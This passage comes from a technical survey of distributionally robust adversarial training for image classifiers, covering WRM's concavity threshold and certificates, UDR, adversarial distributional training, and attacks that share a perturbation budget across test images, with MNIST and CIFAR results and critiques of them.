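Papers give different thresholds because they scale the transport cost differently. Sinha and colleagues state the condition as $\gamma\ge L$ for any transport cost with a curvature of at least 1, such as half the squared distance. Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018), in *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, penalise movement by $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}$ times the squared distance and also put the threshold at $L$. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues penalise it by $\lambda$ times the squared distance and put the threshold at $L/2$. The MNIST experiments use the plain squared distance, so the relevant threshold is $L/2$.

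A one-dimensional example shows what happens near the threshold. Let the loss be $z^2/2$, which has $L=1$, and let the only training point be $z=1$. The adversary maximises $z^2/2-\gamma(z-1)^2$. Setting the derivative $z-2\gamma(z-1)$ to zero gives

$$z=\frac{2\gamma}{2\gamma-1}\qquad\text{for }\gamma>\tfrac12.$$

| Penalty $\gamma$ | Worst point | Distance moved | Loss at the worst point | Loss minus penalty |
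|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 5 | 18 | 3 |
| 0.5 or below | none | unlimited | unlimited | unlimited |

At $\gamma=0.5$ the objective reduces to $z-\tfrac12$, which increases without bound as $z$ grows. Pixel values are bounded, so the corresponding problem for an image always has a maximum, even when gradient ascent fails to find it.

The ascent also slows near the threshold. In the example, a step of size $\eta$ multiplies the remaining distance to the peak by $1-\eta(2\gamma-1)$. With $\eta=0.1$, 15 steps reach the peak almost exactly at $\gamma=2$, but at $\gamma=0.6$ they get only from 1 to about 2.3, well short of the peak at 6. Longer steps would solve the problem in this example, but in a network the most sharply curved direction limits the step size for all the others.

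The condition requires a finite $L$, which rules out ReLU networks because their gradients are discontinuous. Sinha and colleagues illustrated the difference between smooth and ReLU networks with points in the plane, labelled by their distance from the origin, with an empty ring between the classes. They trained a tiny network, with either ReLUs or smooth ELUs, using ERM, one-step adversarial training and WRM at $\gamma=2$. About 70% of the points belonged to the inner class, so a robust classifier should push the boundary outwards into the gap. WRM pushed it further than the other two methods with both activations. Its boundary was symmetrical around the origin with ELUs but lopsided with ReLUs.

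### Convergence of training

Above the threshold, each image has exactly one worst perturbation, which changes smoothly with the network's parameters. Danskin's theorem therefore applies, and the parameter update is exact if the ascent finds the maximum.

Sinha and colleagues prove that, after $T$ updates with a suitable constant step size,

$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F(\theta^t)\|^2\ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{8L_F\Delta}{T}}+\frac{2L_{\theta x}^2}{\gamma-L}\,\delta .$$

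$F$ is the penalised objective, $\Delta$ bounds how far its starting value is above its minimum, and $\sigma^2$ bounds the variance of single-image gradients. $L_F$ is the smoothness constant of $F$ in the parameters, and $L_{\theta x}$ measures how quickly the parameter gradient changes with the image. The formula uses their scaling, which puts the threshold at $L$.

The term with $T$ shrinks at the usual rate for non-convex stochastic training, so four times as many updates halve it. The term with $\delta$ comes from imperfect ascent and does not shrink with more training. It also grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches the threshold, and lowering $\gamma$ from $2L$ to $1.1L$ multiplies it by ten for the same tolerance. The theorem guarantees that the gradient of the objective becomes small on average, but like comparable results for ERM on neural networks, it does not guarantee a global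 minimum.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove a weaker result that does not require the inner problem to be concave. If the loss is convex in $\theta$, the objective at the averaged parameters exceeds its minimum by at most a term that shrinks with the number of updates, plus the adversary's average shortfall from the true maximum. Neural network losses are not convex in their parameters, although they expect something similar to hold near local minima. Without concavity, the shortfall is hard to measure, so the result explains why a better search by the adversary should help training, but it does not certify any trained network.

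### The certificate on worst-case loss

Write $\phi_\gamma(x_i,y_i)$ for the maximum of the penalised objective at training image $i$. By duality, its average plus $\gamma\varepsilon^2$ is an upper bound on the expected loss under any distribution within $\varepsilon$ of the training set. Sinha and colleagues extend this to $P$, the unknown distribution that the training images come from. For a bounded loss, with probability at least $1-e^{-t}$,

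$$\max_{W_2(Q,P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]\ \le\ \gamma\varepsilon^2+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_\gamma(x_i,y_i)+s_n(t),$$

for every budget $\varepsilon$ and every network in the class at once. The term $s_n(t)$ allows for the difference between a finite training set and the true distribution.

In the one-dimensional example, the certificate without $s_n$ at $\gamma=2$ is $2\varepsilon^2+0.67$, and the true worst-case loss is $(1+\varepsilon)^2/2$. Both equal 0.89 at $\varepsilon=1/3$, which is the distance that the adversary moves the point. At $\varepsilon=1$ the certificate is 2.67 and the true loss is 2. At $\varepsilon=3$ they are 18.67 and 8, though a smaller penalty, $\gamma=2/3$, would give a certificate of exactly 8. Certifying large perturbations tightly therefore requires a small $\gamma$, which in a neural network may make the maxima in the formula impossible to compute reliably.

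If gradient ascent stops at a poor local maximum, it underestimates $\phi_\gamma$. The computed certificate is then too low and may be smaller than the true worst-case loss. The formula is valid for any $\gamma$, but its value is easy to compute only under concavity.

The bound also includes a statistical term, $s_n$, which scales with the square root of the ratio of parameters to training images and so is of little use for networks with more parameters than images. Sinha and colleagues concede that the full bound may be too large for security-critical use, and they leave $s_n$ out of their plots. On the synthetic data, the remaining bound was almost equal to the measured worst-case test loss near the training budget. On MNIST, the measured loss also stayed within the remaining bound.

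The statistical term disappears if the aim is only to certify a given set of $N$ labelled test images:

$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\ \max_{\|x'-x_j\|\le\varepsilon}\ell(\theta;x',y_j)\ \le\ \gamma\varepsilon^2+\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N\phi_\gamma(x_j,y_j).$$

The left-hand side is the average loss under the strongest attack with a Euclidean budget for each image. The bound also holds for an attacker who shares the budget across the test images.

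The certificate limits average loss, whereas benchmarks report accuracy. When a model misclassifies an image, it gives the true class a probability of at most one half, so the cross-entropy for that image is at least $\ln2\approx0.69$. A certified average loss of 0.1 therefore allows at most $0.1/0.69$, or about 14%, of the images to be misclassified. The true figure may be much lower, because a few images with very high losses can account for most of the average. *Tight Robustness Certificates and Wasserstein Distributional Attacks for Deep Neural Networks* (Le, 2025) reports tighter certificates than existing methods, with competitive robust accuracy.

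### MNIST with a small training budget

Sinha and colleagues compared five ways of training the same network: ERM, the one-step fast gradient method (FGM), its iterated version (IFGM), PGD training (which they call PGM) and WRM. The network has three convolutional layers with ELU activations and a fully connected output layer. WRM used a $\gamma$ of about 0.37, and the other adversarial methods used the matched Euclidean budget.

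At this $\gamma$ the per-image problem is concave wherever the loss's curvature is below $2\times0.37=0.74$. Sinha and colleagues found it concave for 98% of the training images, but they describe checking this approximately, by computing the second derivatives of the loss at each training image. This check can miss sharper curvature a short distance away, so 98% probably overstates how often the guarantee applies.

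The five networks had nearly the same clean accuracy, but under PGD attacks WRM had the lowest error and ERM the highest. This held for attacks in the Euclidean norm, which the adversarial methods had trained against, and in the maximum norm, which they had not. One-step and iterated fast-gradient attacks produced the same pattern.

Sinha and colleagues published these results only as curves of error against attack budget, so it is hard to state WRM's lead over PGD training in percentage points. The ordering is clear from the plots, but it comes from one easy dataset and one small network.

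They also attacked single test digits, gradually lowering the penalty until each network misclassified the image. For a handwritten 8, the IFGM network's first wrong prediction was 2, the PGD-trained network's was 0, and the other three networks' was 3. The perturbed images that fooled WRM tended to resemble the digit it predicted. If that holds generally, an attacker has to change what the image shows to fool WRM, but a few example digits are not enough to establish this.

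### MNIST with a larger training budget

In another experiment, Sinha and colleagues trained WRM networks at many values of $\gamma$ and attacked them all with one fixed penalised adversary. Error rose smoothly when the attacker was stronger than the adversary used in training. Lowering $\gamma$ improved robustness, but each reduction helped less. They attribute the shrinking gains to the inner problem becoming hard to solve at small $\gamma$.

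They then repeated the five-way comparison with $\gamma$ halved to about 0.18 and larger attacks at test time. Concavity now failed for over 10% of the training images, and the differences between the methods were less apparent. A failing inner search would explain this, since WRM's advantage should fade as its perturbations fall short of the true maxima. However, the other methods' budgets depended on WRM's, so they were larger too, and PGD training at a larger budget should do better against large attacks even if WRM's search works perfectly. The experiment cannot separate these explanations, though running the WRM adversary with more steps and several starting points would have helped.

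The clearest difference between small and large attacks appeared when FGM, IFGM and PGD training used the maximum norm, while WRM kept its Euclidean penalty. WRM matched the other methods when the training budget was small. With a large budget, it had lower error on clean images and under small attacks in both norms, but higher error under large attacks, with the widest gap in the maximum norm.

This pattern is probably due in part to the large maximum-norm budgets that the matching rule assigns to the other methods. Large budgets tend to lower accuracy on clean images and under small attacks, and raise it under large attacks. WRM's better and worse results are both consistent with this trade-off, so they do not show that penalised training is inherently better for small perturbations or worse for large ones.

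Sinha and colleagues also tried a version of WRM with a maximum-norm penalty. This version loses the convergence guarantee, even at large $\gamma$, because the penalty does not add downward curvature in all directions. Once one pixel has changed by 0.3, every other pixel can change by up to 0.3 without increasing the penalty. Ordinary gradient ascent also works badly, because the penalty's gradient acts only on the pixels that have changed most.

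Their substitute takes a gradient step on the loss and then cuts every pixel change larger than a threshold $\beta$ down to $\beta$. The threshold satisfies

$$\sum_{j:\,|v_j|>\beta}\big(|v_j|-\beta\big)=\kappa\beta,$$

where $v_j$ is the change to pixel $j$ before the cut and $\kappa$ is twice the penalty times the step size. For changes of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 with $\kappa=1$, the threshold is 0.27. The first two changes fall to 0.27 and the third stays at 0.1.

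All the methods in this comparison used the maximum norm for training, and the trends were similar, with WRM doing well against small attacks and worse against large ones. The difference in norms therefore cannot fully explain WRM's weakness under large attacks, although the cut-off procedure is a heuristic and may miss the worst perturbations.

### Whether the losses under large attacks matter

Sinha and colleagues reply that defences built for the maximum norm offer little reassurance against large perturbations, because large attacks in that norm can make an image unreadable. They suggest that progress on large perturbations may require measuring perturbation size in other ways.

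The reply is right about budgets of 0.5 and above, where an attacker can turn every image grey and no classifier could recover the digit. But Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at 0.3. At that budget, a white pixel with a value of 1 can fall no lower than 0.7 and a black pixel can rise no higher than 0.3, so turning every value above 0.5 white and every other value black would restore the digit. Errors at 0.3 are therefore real failures of the classifier, even though the perturbations are plainly visible.

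The reply addresses only the maximum norm, so it does not explain why WRM also did worse than the other methods under large Euclidean attacks, though by a smaller margin. The results support WRM for small perturbations on MNIST but give no reason to prefer it for large ones, which is close to what Sinha and colleagues claim.

### Whether the guarantee covers only weak adversaries

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues object to the guarantee itself because the smoothness constant of a neural network is very hard to bound. Even computing the constant that limits how fast a network's output can change is NP-hard, and known upper bounds reach about a million for AlexNet, an early image network. Bounding how fast the gradient can change is generally no easier. They argue that if $\gamma$ is high enough to guarantee concavity, the adversary barely moves the images and the method reduces almost to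 ERM, so useful values of $\gamma$ are far below the threshold.

The effect is easy to quantify. Suppose the loss gradient at a clean image has length $g$. At the worst point the pull of the penalty, $2\gamma d$, equals the gradient there, which is at most $g+Ld$. The distance moved therefore satisfies

$$d\ \le\ \frac{g}{2\gamma-L}.$$

If the best available bound on $L$ were a million and $\gamma$ were equal to it, an image with $g=1$ could move by at most one millionth, far less than one grey level in an image file (about 0.004). Training against that adversary would be practically the same as ERM.

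The objection is weaker when $L$ is small. In the one-dimensional example at $\gamma=0.6$, the problem is strongly concave and the adversary still moves the point from 1 to 6. A network's smoothness constant also changes during training, and robust training tends to flatten the loss. On MNIST, concavity held at 98% of the training images with a $\gamma$ of only 0.37, and the trained network made clearly fewer errors under attack than the ERM network, so WRM had not reduced to ERM.

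A condition that held everywhere at $\gamma=0.37$ would be valuable in itself. Take an image that the network classifies with a loss and gradient close to zero. If the curvature never exceeds $2\gamma$, the loss at distance $d$ is at most $\gamma d^2$, and it cannot reach the $\ln 2$ needed for a mistake until

$$d=\sqrt{\frac{\ln2}{\gamma}}\approx1.37,$$

about 15% of the average length of an MNIST image. At $\gamma=1000$, the same argument protects only a distance of 0.026. But Sinha and colleagues did not show that the condition held everywhere. They found it at most training images, and halving $\gamma$ was enough to break it for over a tenth of them. The objection therefore succeeds against the proof for large perturbations and for large networks, and fails as a claim that WRM cannot improve on ERM in the concave regime.

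Another way to satisfy the condition is to lower $L$ instead of raising $\gamma$. Farnia and colleagues bound the smoothness constant using the spectral norms of the weight matrices, where the spectral norm of a layer is the most it can stretch any input. With $d$ layers of norms $s_1,\dots,s_d$, smooth units and a suitably smooth loss,

$$L\ \le\ \Big(\prod_{i=1}^d s_i\Big)\sum_{i=1}^d\prod_{j=1}^i s_j .$$

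For four layers, as in the MNIST network, the bound is 480 if every norm is 2 and 4 if every norm is 1. Spectral normalisation, which rescales the weights during training, can therefore lower the provable threshold for $\gamma$ from 240 to 2. Reaching 0.37 would require norms of about 0.76. The scores of such a network could change by at most 0.33 per unit of movement in the input, which would cap its average confidence on two digits of different classes 10 units apart at about 91%.

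Farnia and colleagues tested spectral normalisation mainly to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy under attack. On CIFAR-10, it raised an AlexNet's accuracy under attack by 4 percentage points with WRM, 9 with one-step training and 11 with PGD training. Controlling the weights therefore helped the methods without a concavity guarantee more than it helped WRM.

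## Adversarial training methods rewritten as distributionally robust training

WRM replaces the limit on each image's perturbation with a penalty. Other distributional methods keep the training loop of adversarial training and change only the constraints on the adversary, so they can be compared more directly with the standard method.

### A stored budget for each image

Staib and Jegelka train against an adversary with a hard perturbation budget shared across images. Their algorithm stores a budget for each training image, which is the distance the adversary may move it, and initializes each one to the overall budget. At each training step, the adversary pools the budgets of the images in the batch and redistributes them, giving more to images with larger loss gradients. The network trains on the perturbed batch, and the algorithm keeps the new budgets until those images come up again.

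The method can shift perturbation budget only between images in the same batch. With small batches, its one-step version trained unstably and misclassified many clean digits, and larger batches largely fixed this.

On MNIST, Staib and Jegelka trained each adversarial method except WRM with a maximum-norm budget of 0.1, then attacked all the networks with the iterated fast gradient method at budgets up to 0.2. These perturbations are visible and change each pixel by up to 51 grey levels. Iterated adversarial training had the lowest error, followed by iterated DRO and one-step adversarial training, which were about equal. One-step DRO and WRM came next, with roughly equal error, and ERM had the highest. The order was much the same under a Euclidean attack, although WRM was the only method trained in that norm.

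This conflicts with the MNIST results of Sinha and colleagues, where WRM had the lowest error under small attacks. Poor tuning probably doesn't explain the conflict, because Staib and Jegelka tried nine penalties for WRM and kept the best, 0.001. If the two papers scale the penalty alike, this value is far below the 0.37 that Sinha and colleagues used, and the concavity guarantee almost certainly did not hold.

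Staib and Jegelka suggest two reasons why DRO did worse than adversarial training. Their algorithms may not find the worst distribution, or DRO may make the network more robust to the stronger adversary but raise its loss under per-image attacks. The second would be unsurprising, because every attack in the experiment had a per-image budget, like the attacks used in adversarial training.

### One objective for PGD training, TRADES and MART

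By 2022 plain PGD training was no longer the strongest baseline. TRADES (Zhang and colleagues, 2019) trains for accuracy on the clean image and penalises the largest change in the predicted probabilities that a perturbation within the budget can cause. MART, from the same year, gives this penalty more weight on images where the network is unsure of the true class. WRM's objective contains only the perturbed image, so it cannot compare clean and perturbed predictions.

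Bui, Le and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Wasserstein Distributional Robustness Framework for Adversarial Training*, solve this by giving the adversary two copies of each image. A training point becomes $z=(x,x,y)$, and the adversary may turn it into $z'=(x',x'',y')$ at the cost

$$c(z,z')=c_X(x,x')+\infty\cdot c_X(x,x'')+\infty\cdot\mathbf 1\{y\ne y'\}.$$

Changing the second copy or the label costs infinitely much, so only the first copy moves. The loss can then use both. Write $\mathrm{CE}$ for cross-entropy, $\mathrm{KL}$ for the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two sets of predicted probabilities, and $\beta$ for the weight on the robust part:

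- For PGD training, $g_\theta=\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{CE}(x',y)$.
- For TRADES, $g_\theta=\mathrm{CE}(x,y)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(x',x)$.
- For MART, $g_\theta=\mathrm{BCE}(x,y)+\beta\,(1-p_y(x))\,\mathrm{KL}(x',x)$, where $p_y(x)$ is the probability of the true class and $\mathrm{BCE}$ adds to cross-entropy a term that penalises confidence in the most likely wrong class.

Duality gives one training problem for all of them:

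$$\min_{\theta,\ \gamma\ge0}\ \Big\{\gamma\varepsilon+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\max_{x'}\big[g_\theta(x',x_i,y_i)-\gamma\,c_X(x',x_i)\big]\Big\}.$$

Bui and colleagues recover the standard methods by making the cost infinite beyond a distance $\varepsilon$. Every permitted $x'$ then has $c_X\le\varepsilon$, so $\gamma\varepsilon-\gamma c_X$ is never negative, and the expression in braces is at least the adversarial training objective. It exceeds that objective by at most $\gamma\varepsilon$, which vanishes as $\gamma$ goes to 0. Minimizing over $\gamma$ therefore gives the objective of ordinary PGD training, TRADES or MART.

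In this special case the penalty drops out, and the infinite cost alone enforces the limit on each image separately. The result resembles the order-infinity equivalence, extended to losses that compare two images. The framework therefore contains the standard methods, but whether any other method in it trains a better network has to be tested experimentally.

### The soft limit and the training loop

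Bui and colleagues call their method UDR, for unified distributional robustness. It replaces the infinite cost with a steep one:

$$\hat c(x,x')=\begin{cases}c_X(x,x') & \text{if } c_X(x,x')<\varepsilon,\\[2pt] \varepsilon+\dfrac{c_X(x,x')-\varepsilon}{\tau} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

A small $\tau$ makes the limit nearly hard. In experiments, UDR worked well with $\tau$ set to twice the attack's step size, or 4/255 on CIFAR-10. With a maximum-norm cost, the transport cost is then 0.03 for moving an image by 8/255 and 0.28, nine times as much, for moving it by 9/255. *Optimal Transport Regularized Divergences* (2023) likewise identifies this soft penalty as the way UDR generalises the earlier methods.

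The training loop is that of PGD training, with two changes. In place of the projection, each step of the attack ends by pulling the image back by $\alpha\gamma\nabla\hat c$, where $\alpha$ is the step size. Then, before each update of $\theta$, the penalty changes by the rule

$$\gamma\leftarrow\gamma-\eta_\gamma\Big(\varepsilon-\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\hat c(x_i',x_i)\Big),$$

where $N$ is the batch size and $\eta_\gamma$ a small learning rate.

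If the batch has moved less than $\varepsilon$ on average, $\gamma$ falls and later images can move further. If it has moved more, $\gamma$ rises and later images can't move as far. Bui and colleagues regard this adjustment as UDR's main advance over WRM, whose fixed penalty treats every image in isolation.

On CIFAR-10, the implementation departs from the theory by using half the squared Euclidean distance for the pull, because the gradient of the maximum norm acts on a single pixel. The update of $\gamma$ still measures distance in the maximum norm. On MNIST, both use the maximum norm, so each pull affects only one pixel.

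### Accuracy at the training budget

Bui and colleagues trained each standard method and its UDR version on the same network, using a small convolutional network for MNIST and a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They attacked the trained models with 200-step PGD and with AutoAttack. The perturbation budgets, measured in the maximum norm, were 0.3 on MNIST, 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 0.01 (about 2.5/255) on CIFAR-100. Each cell lists the standard method first and the UDR version second.

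| Dataset and method | Clean accuracy (%) | Under PGD (%) | Under AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD training | 99.4 → 99.5 | 94.0 → 94.3 | 88.9 → 90.0 |
| MNIST, TRADES | 99.4 → 99.4 | 95.1 → 96.9 | 90.9 → 92.2 |
| MNIST, MART | 99.3 → 99.3 | 94.7 → 96.0 | 90.6 → 92.3 |
| CIFAR-10, PGD training | 86.4 → 86.4 | 46.0 → 48.9 | 42.5 → 44.8 |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 80.8 → 84.4 | 51.9 → 53.6 | 49.1 → 49.9 |
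| CIFAR-10, MART | 81.9 → 80.1 | 53.3 → 54.1 | 48.2 → 49.1 |
| CIFAR-100, PGD training | 72.4 → 73.5 | 41.7 → 45.1 | 39.3 → 41.9 |
| CIFAR-100, TRADES | 68.1 → 69.6 | 49.7 → 49.9 | 46.7 → 47.8 |
| CIFAR-100, MART | 68.1 → 67.5 | 49.8 → 52.0 | 44.8 → 48.5 |

The UDR version is more robust in every pair, usually with little or no loss of clean accuracy. Bui and colleagues write that UDR improves on PGD training by more than 3 points against every attack on both colour datasets, but the AutoAttack gains are 2.3 and 2.6 points. They also ran AutoAttack on only 1,000 test images, so the 0.8-point gain for TRADES on CIFAR-10 is a difference of eight images.

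A better test on CIFAR-10 used a larger network, a WideResNet-34-10, and the full test set. PGD training without the clean-image term reached 52.12% accuracy under AutoAttack, and its UDR version reached 52.98%. UDR raised TRADES from 53.82% to 54.45%, and adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the network's parameters during training, from 53.91% to 54.40%. All three gains are below one percentage point, and RobustBench already listed 56.17% for weight perturbation combined with TRADES, with no distributional component.

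The same networks differed more under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a Euclidean perturbation with no hard limit on its size. UDR gained an average of 5.25 points over PGD training, 1.92 over TRADES and 4.91 over weight perturbation across three settings of the attack. None of the networks had been trained against this attack.

### Larger test budgets

UDR looks most impressive on MNIST when the test budget exceeds the training budget of 0.3. Accuracy under PGD was:

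| Training | 0.325 | 0.35 | 0.375 | 0.4 | 0.425 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 67.8% | 21.1% | 6.8% | 2.3% | 1.2% |
| PGD training, UDR version | 92.9% | 90.1% | 79.2% | 22.3% | 3.8% |
| TRADES | 85.2% | 34.4% | 5.8% | 0.6% | 0.1% |
| TRADES, UDR version | 96.9% | 95.8% | 95.1% | 94.5% | 88.5% |
| MART | 66.1% | 9.4% | 0.9% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| MART, UDR version | 95.0% | 94.1% | 92.8% | 88.8% | 37.7% |

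Some of these figures must be too high. True robust accuracy cannot rise with the perturbation budget, but the UDR version of TRADES scored 92.2% under AutoAttack at 0.3 and 94.5% under PGD at 0.4. Bui and colleagues did not run AutoAttack at the larger budgets, so nobody knows how much of the gap would remain under that attack.

Training with a larger perturbation limit could also produce this pattern. Standard PGD training loses the most accuracy at test perturbations between 0.325 and 0.35, and its UDR version between 0.375 and 0.4, as if UDR had trained with a limit about 0.05 higher. On MNIST the pull acts on one pixel at a time, so the other pixels could easily have moved by more than 0.3. Standard PGD training at 0.35 or 0.4 would have tested this, but the paper includes no such run for MNIST.

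On the colour datasets, UDR's advantage does not grow much with the perturbation budget. As the CIFAR-10 budget rises from 8/255 to 20/255, UDR's lead over PGD training grows from 2.9 to 3.5 points and its lead over TRADES from 1.7 to 1.8. At 20/255, UDR nearly doubles the accuracy of PGD training, from 3.6% to 7.1%, but both networks misclassify over 90% of images. Bui and colleagues also trained CIFAR-100 networks at the usual 8/255. UDR led PGD training by 3.7 points at that budget and by 1.1 at 20/255, and its average leads over TRADES and MART were 0.52 and 0.67 points.

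### Larger perturbations or a shared budget

For CIFAR-10, Bui and colleagues did check whether larger training perturbations explain the gain. By the end of training, UDR's adversary moved 78% of pixels slightly past the limit of 0.031, and the average maximum-norm distance was 0.034. They therefore trained standard PGD networks at 0.034 and 0.037:

| Training | PGD at 8/255 | PGD at 20/255 | Average gain over six budgets |
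|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training at 0.031 | 46.0% | 3.6% | – |
| PGD training at 0.034 | 46.7% | 3.7% | 0.75 |
| PGD training at 0.037 | 44.9% | 3.8% | −0.07 |
| UDR at 0.031 | 48.9% | 7.1% | 3.08 |

The larger limit reproduced about a quarter of the gain. Fixing the limit at 16/255, or gradually raising or lowering it between 8/255 and 16/255, also did not match UDR.

It is unclear whether the rest of the gain comes from sharing a budget across images. In a two-dimensional example with three clusters of points, UDR's adversary moved points near the decision boundary further and left distant ones close to where they started, as the theory describes. UDR reached 82.6% robust accuracy in this example, against 74.5% for PGD training. On CIFAR-10, however, no pixel moved more than 10% beyond the limit, and the share of pixels well inside it was almost the same as under PGD (19.5% against 19.7%).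 This looks much more like a slightly larger budget for each image than an adversary concentrating on vulnerable images.

It is also unclear how active the penalty was. Bui and colleagues report that $\gamma$ tends to fall to 0 during training because the average movement stays below $\varepsilon$. At $\gamma=0$ the pull disappears, and ten steps of 2/255 could move a pixel by 20/255. That account is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 measurements, in which the average maximum-norm distance was above $\varepsilon$ but no pixel moved more than $1.1\varepsilon$. Running UDR with a constant $\gamma$ would have isolated the effect of adapting it.

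Bui and colleagues reran WRM on CIFAR-10 and judged it uncompetitive based on its result at $\gamma=0.5$, where it had 83.7% clean accuracy and 39.8% under AutoAttack. But at $\gamma=0.1$, WRM reached 45.2% under AutoAttack, slightly above both PGD training (42.5%) and the UDR version of PGD (44.8%), though its clean accuracy fell to 71.6%. WRM with a fixed penalty could therefore match their robustness to small perturbations, but with clean accuracy about 15 points lower. On MNIST, with perturbations of size 0.3, WRM reached only 4.5% under AutoAttack.

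The choice of when to stop training can also distort such comparisons. *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) reran the UDR version of PGD training for 200 epochs and found severe robust overfitting, in which accuracy on attacked test images peaks during training and then declines, as it does in standard adversarial training. Accuracy fell from 53.23% to 46.60% in one setting, from 29.35% to 22.07% in a second and from 55.82% to 49.01% in a third. Stopping at the peak rather than at the end therefore raises accuracy by about 7 points, more than twice UDR's gain over PGD training on CIFAR-10.

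Bai and colleagues (2025) enforce the shared budget directly. They briefly fine-tune networks that already resist per-image attacks against an adversary of order 2, with a projection that keeps the perturbed images within the budget. They aim to add robustness to shared-budget attacks without losing per-image robustness.

### A distribution of perturbations for each image

Dong, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning*, use the word "distributional" differently. PGD finds one bad perturbation per image, and restarts from random points tend to find similar ones. Adversarial distributional training (ADT) instead learns a probability distribution $p_i$ over the perturbations of image $i$, all within its per-image budget:

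$$\min_\theta\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ \max_{p_i}\Big\{\mathbb E_{\delta\sim p_i}\big[\ell(\theta;x_i+\delta,y_i)\big]+\lambda H(p_i)\Big\}.$$

$H$ is the entropy, which is larger for more spread-out distributions, and $\lambda$ is its weight. Without the entropy term, the best $p_i$ would put all its probability on the worst perturbation, and ADT would reduce to adversarial training. With the entropy term and no restriction on the shape of $p_i$, the best density is proportional to $e^{\ell/\lambda}$. At the weight Dong and colleagues used, 0.01, a perturbation would then be about 150 times as likely as one whose loss is 0.05 lower.

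Dong and colleagues call adversarial distributional training (ADT) essentially different from distributionally robust optimization (DRO) because ADT does not model a change in the data distribution. ADT limits the perturbation of each image separately, whereas Wasserstein DRO of finite order limits only an average over images, so it can perturb some images more by perturbing others less. Formally, ADT uses the same adversary as order-infinity Wasserstein DRO, with an added entropy term.

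The explicit version of ADT sets each pixel's change to $\varepsilon\tanh(u)$, where $u$ is Gaussian with a learned mean and variance. The tanh function keeps every change within the budget $\varepsilon$. Fitting the distribution takes seven gradient steps with five random samples each, so training takes about five times as long as PGD training. A faster version trains a generator network to output the means and variances, and runs nearly twice as fast as PGD training. In a third version, the generator turns random noise directly into perturbations.

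Dong and colleagues tested with small perturbation budgets: 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. They counted an image as robust only if six attacks all failed, but the six did not include AutoAttack. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then robust accuracy.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 86.91%, 48.26% | 61.45%, 24.49% | 95.07%, 73.38% |
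| ADT, explicit | 86.89%, 50.56% | 62.70%, 27.13% | 95.70%, 75.55% |
| ADT, generator | 87.82%, 50.04% | 62.84%, 26.87% | 95.67%, 75.00% |
| ADT, generator with noise | 88.00%, 49.81% | 64.07%, 26.80% | 95.62%, 74.13% |

Explicit ADT also improved TRADES on CIFAR-10, from 52.64% to 54.21%. It beat PGD training 56.27% to 54.37% under the strongest setting of SPSA, an attack that estimates gradients from the network's outputs. Gradient masking is therefore unlikely to explain its gains.

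The diversity of ADT's perturbations is a more likely explanation for these gains than a larger budget or a stronger adversary. ADT keeps every perturbation within the per-image limit, and its adversary is only slightly stronger than PGD. Against the PGD-trained network, the explicit distributions cut accuracy to 49.97%, compared with 50.03% for 20-step PGD. When Dong and colleagues trained with a generator that produced one perturbation per image, accuracy under 100-step PGD was 47.14%, compared with 51.26% for the generator version of ADT. However, they had failed to reproduce the published results of that single-perturbation method, so it may have been a weak baseline. Raising the entropy weight from zero also improved robustness up to a point, beyond which robustness declined.

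Changing the network and training recipe improved robustness more than replacing PGD training with ADT did. Dong and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 comparison with a larger network, early stopping and a better-chosen weight decay, which keeps parameters small. The accuracy of PGD training under a 100-step PGD attack rose from 49.40% to 54.20%. Explicit ADT reached 55.01%, so its lead shrank from 2.3 points to 0.8, and the generator versions led by 0.4 and 0.2 points. UDR's lead over PGD training under AutoAttack shrank similarly, from 2.3 points to 0.9, when Bui and colleagues used a larger network and a stronger recipe. Both teams changed the network and the recipe together, so their results don't show how much each change contributed, but the larger gains appeared only against the weaker baselines.

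## Attacks that share one perturbation budget across all test images

WRM, UDR and the DRO method of Staib and Jegelka let the training adversary perturb some images more than others, but their published robust accuracies come almost entirely from attacks that apply the same perturbation limit to every test image. Bai and colleagues pointed out this mismatch in 2023 and built an attack that shares one perturbation budget across the whole test set.

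An attack with a shared budget can leave already misclassified images unchanged, perturb vulnerable images just enough to cause an error, and use the rest of the budget on images that need larger perturbations than a per-image limit allows.

### The cheapest errors first

Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2021), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, reduce the strongest attack of order 1 to a shopping problem. Let $d_i$ be the distance from image $i$ to the nearest input that the classifier gets wrong, with $d_i=0$ if it already gets the image wrong. If $v_i$ is the share of the test set's total weight that the attacker moves from image $i$ to that nearest error, the worst-case error is

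$$\max_v\ \sum_{i=1}^n v_i\qquad\text{subject to}\qquad \sum_{i=1}^n d_i\,v_i\le\varepsilon,\quad 0\le v_i\le\tfrac1n.$$

This is a fractional knapsack problem. All errors count equally and differ only in how much of the budget they use, so the best strategy is to start with the errors that use the least and continue until the budget runs out. For order $p$, an error on image $i$ uses $d_i^{\,p}$ of a total budget of $\varepsilon^p$.

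Take four test images at distances 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and 1.5 from misclassification, and let $\varepsilon=0.5$. A per-image attack reaches the first two, so the worst-case error is 50%. Each image carries a quarter of the weight, which gives these prices under a shared budget:

| Distance | Price at order 1 | Running total | Price at order 2 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
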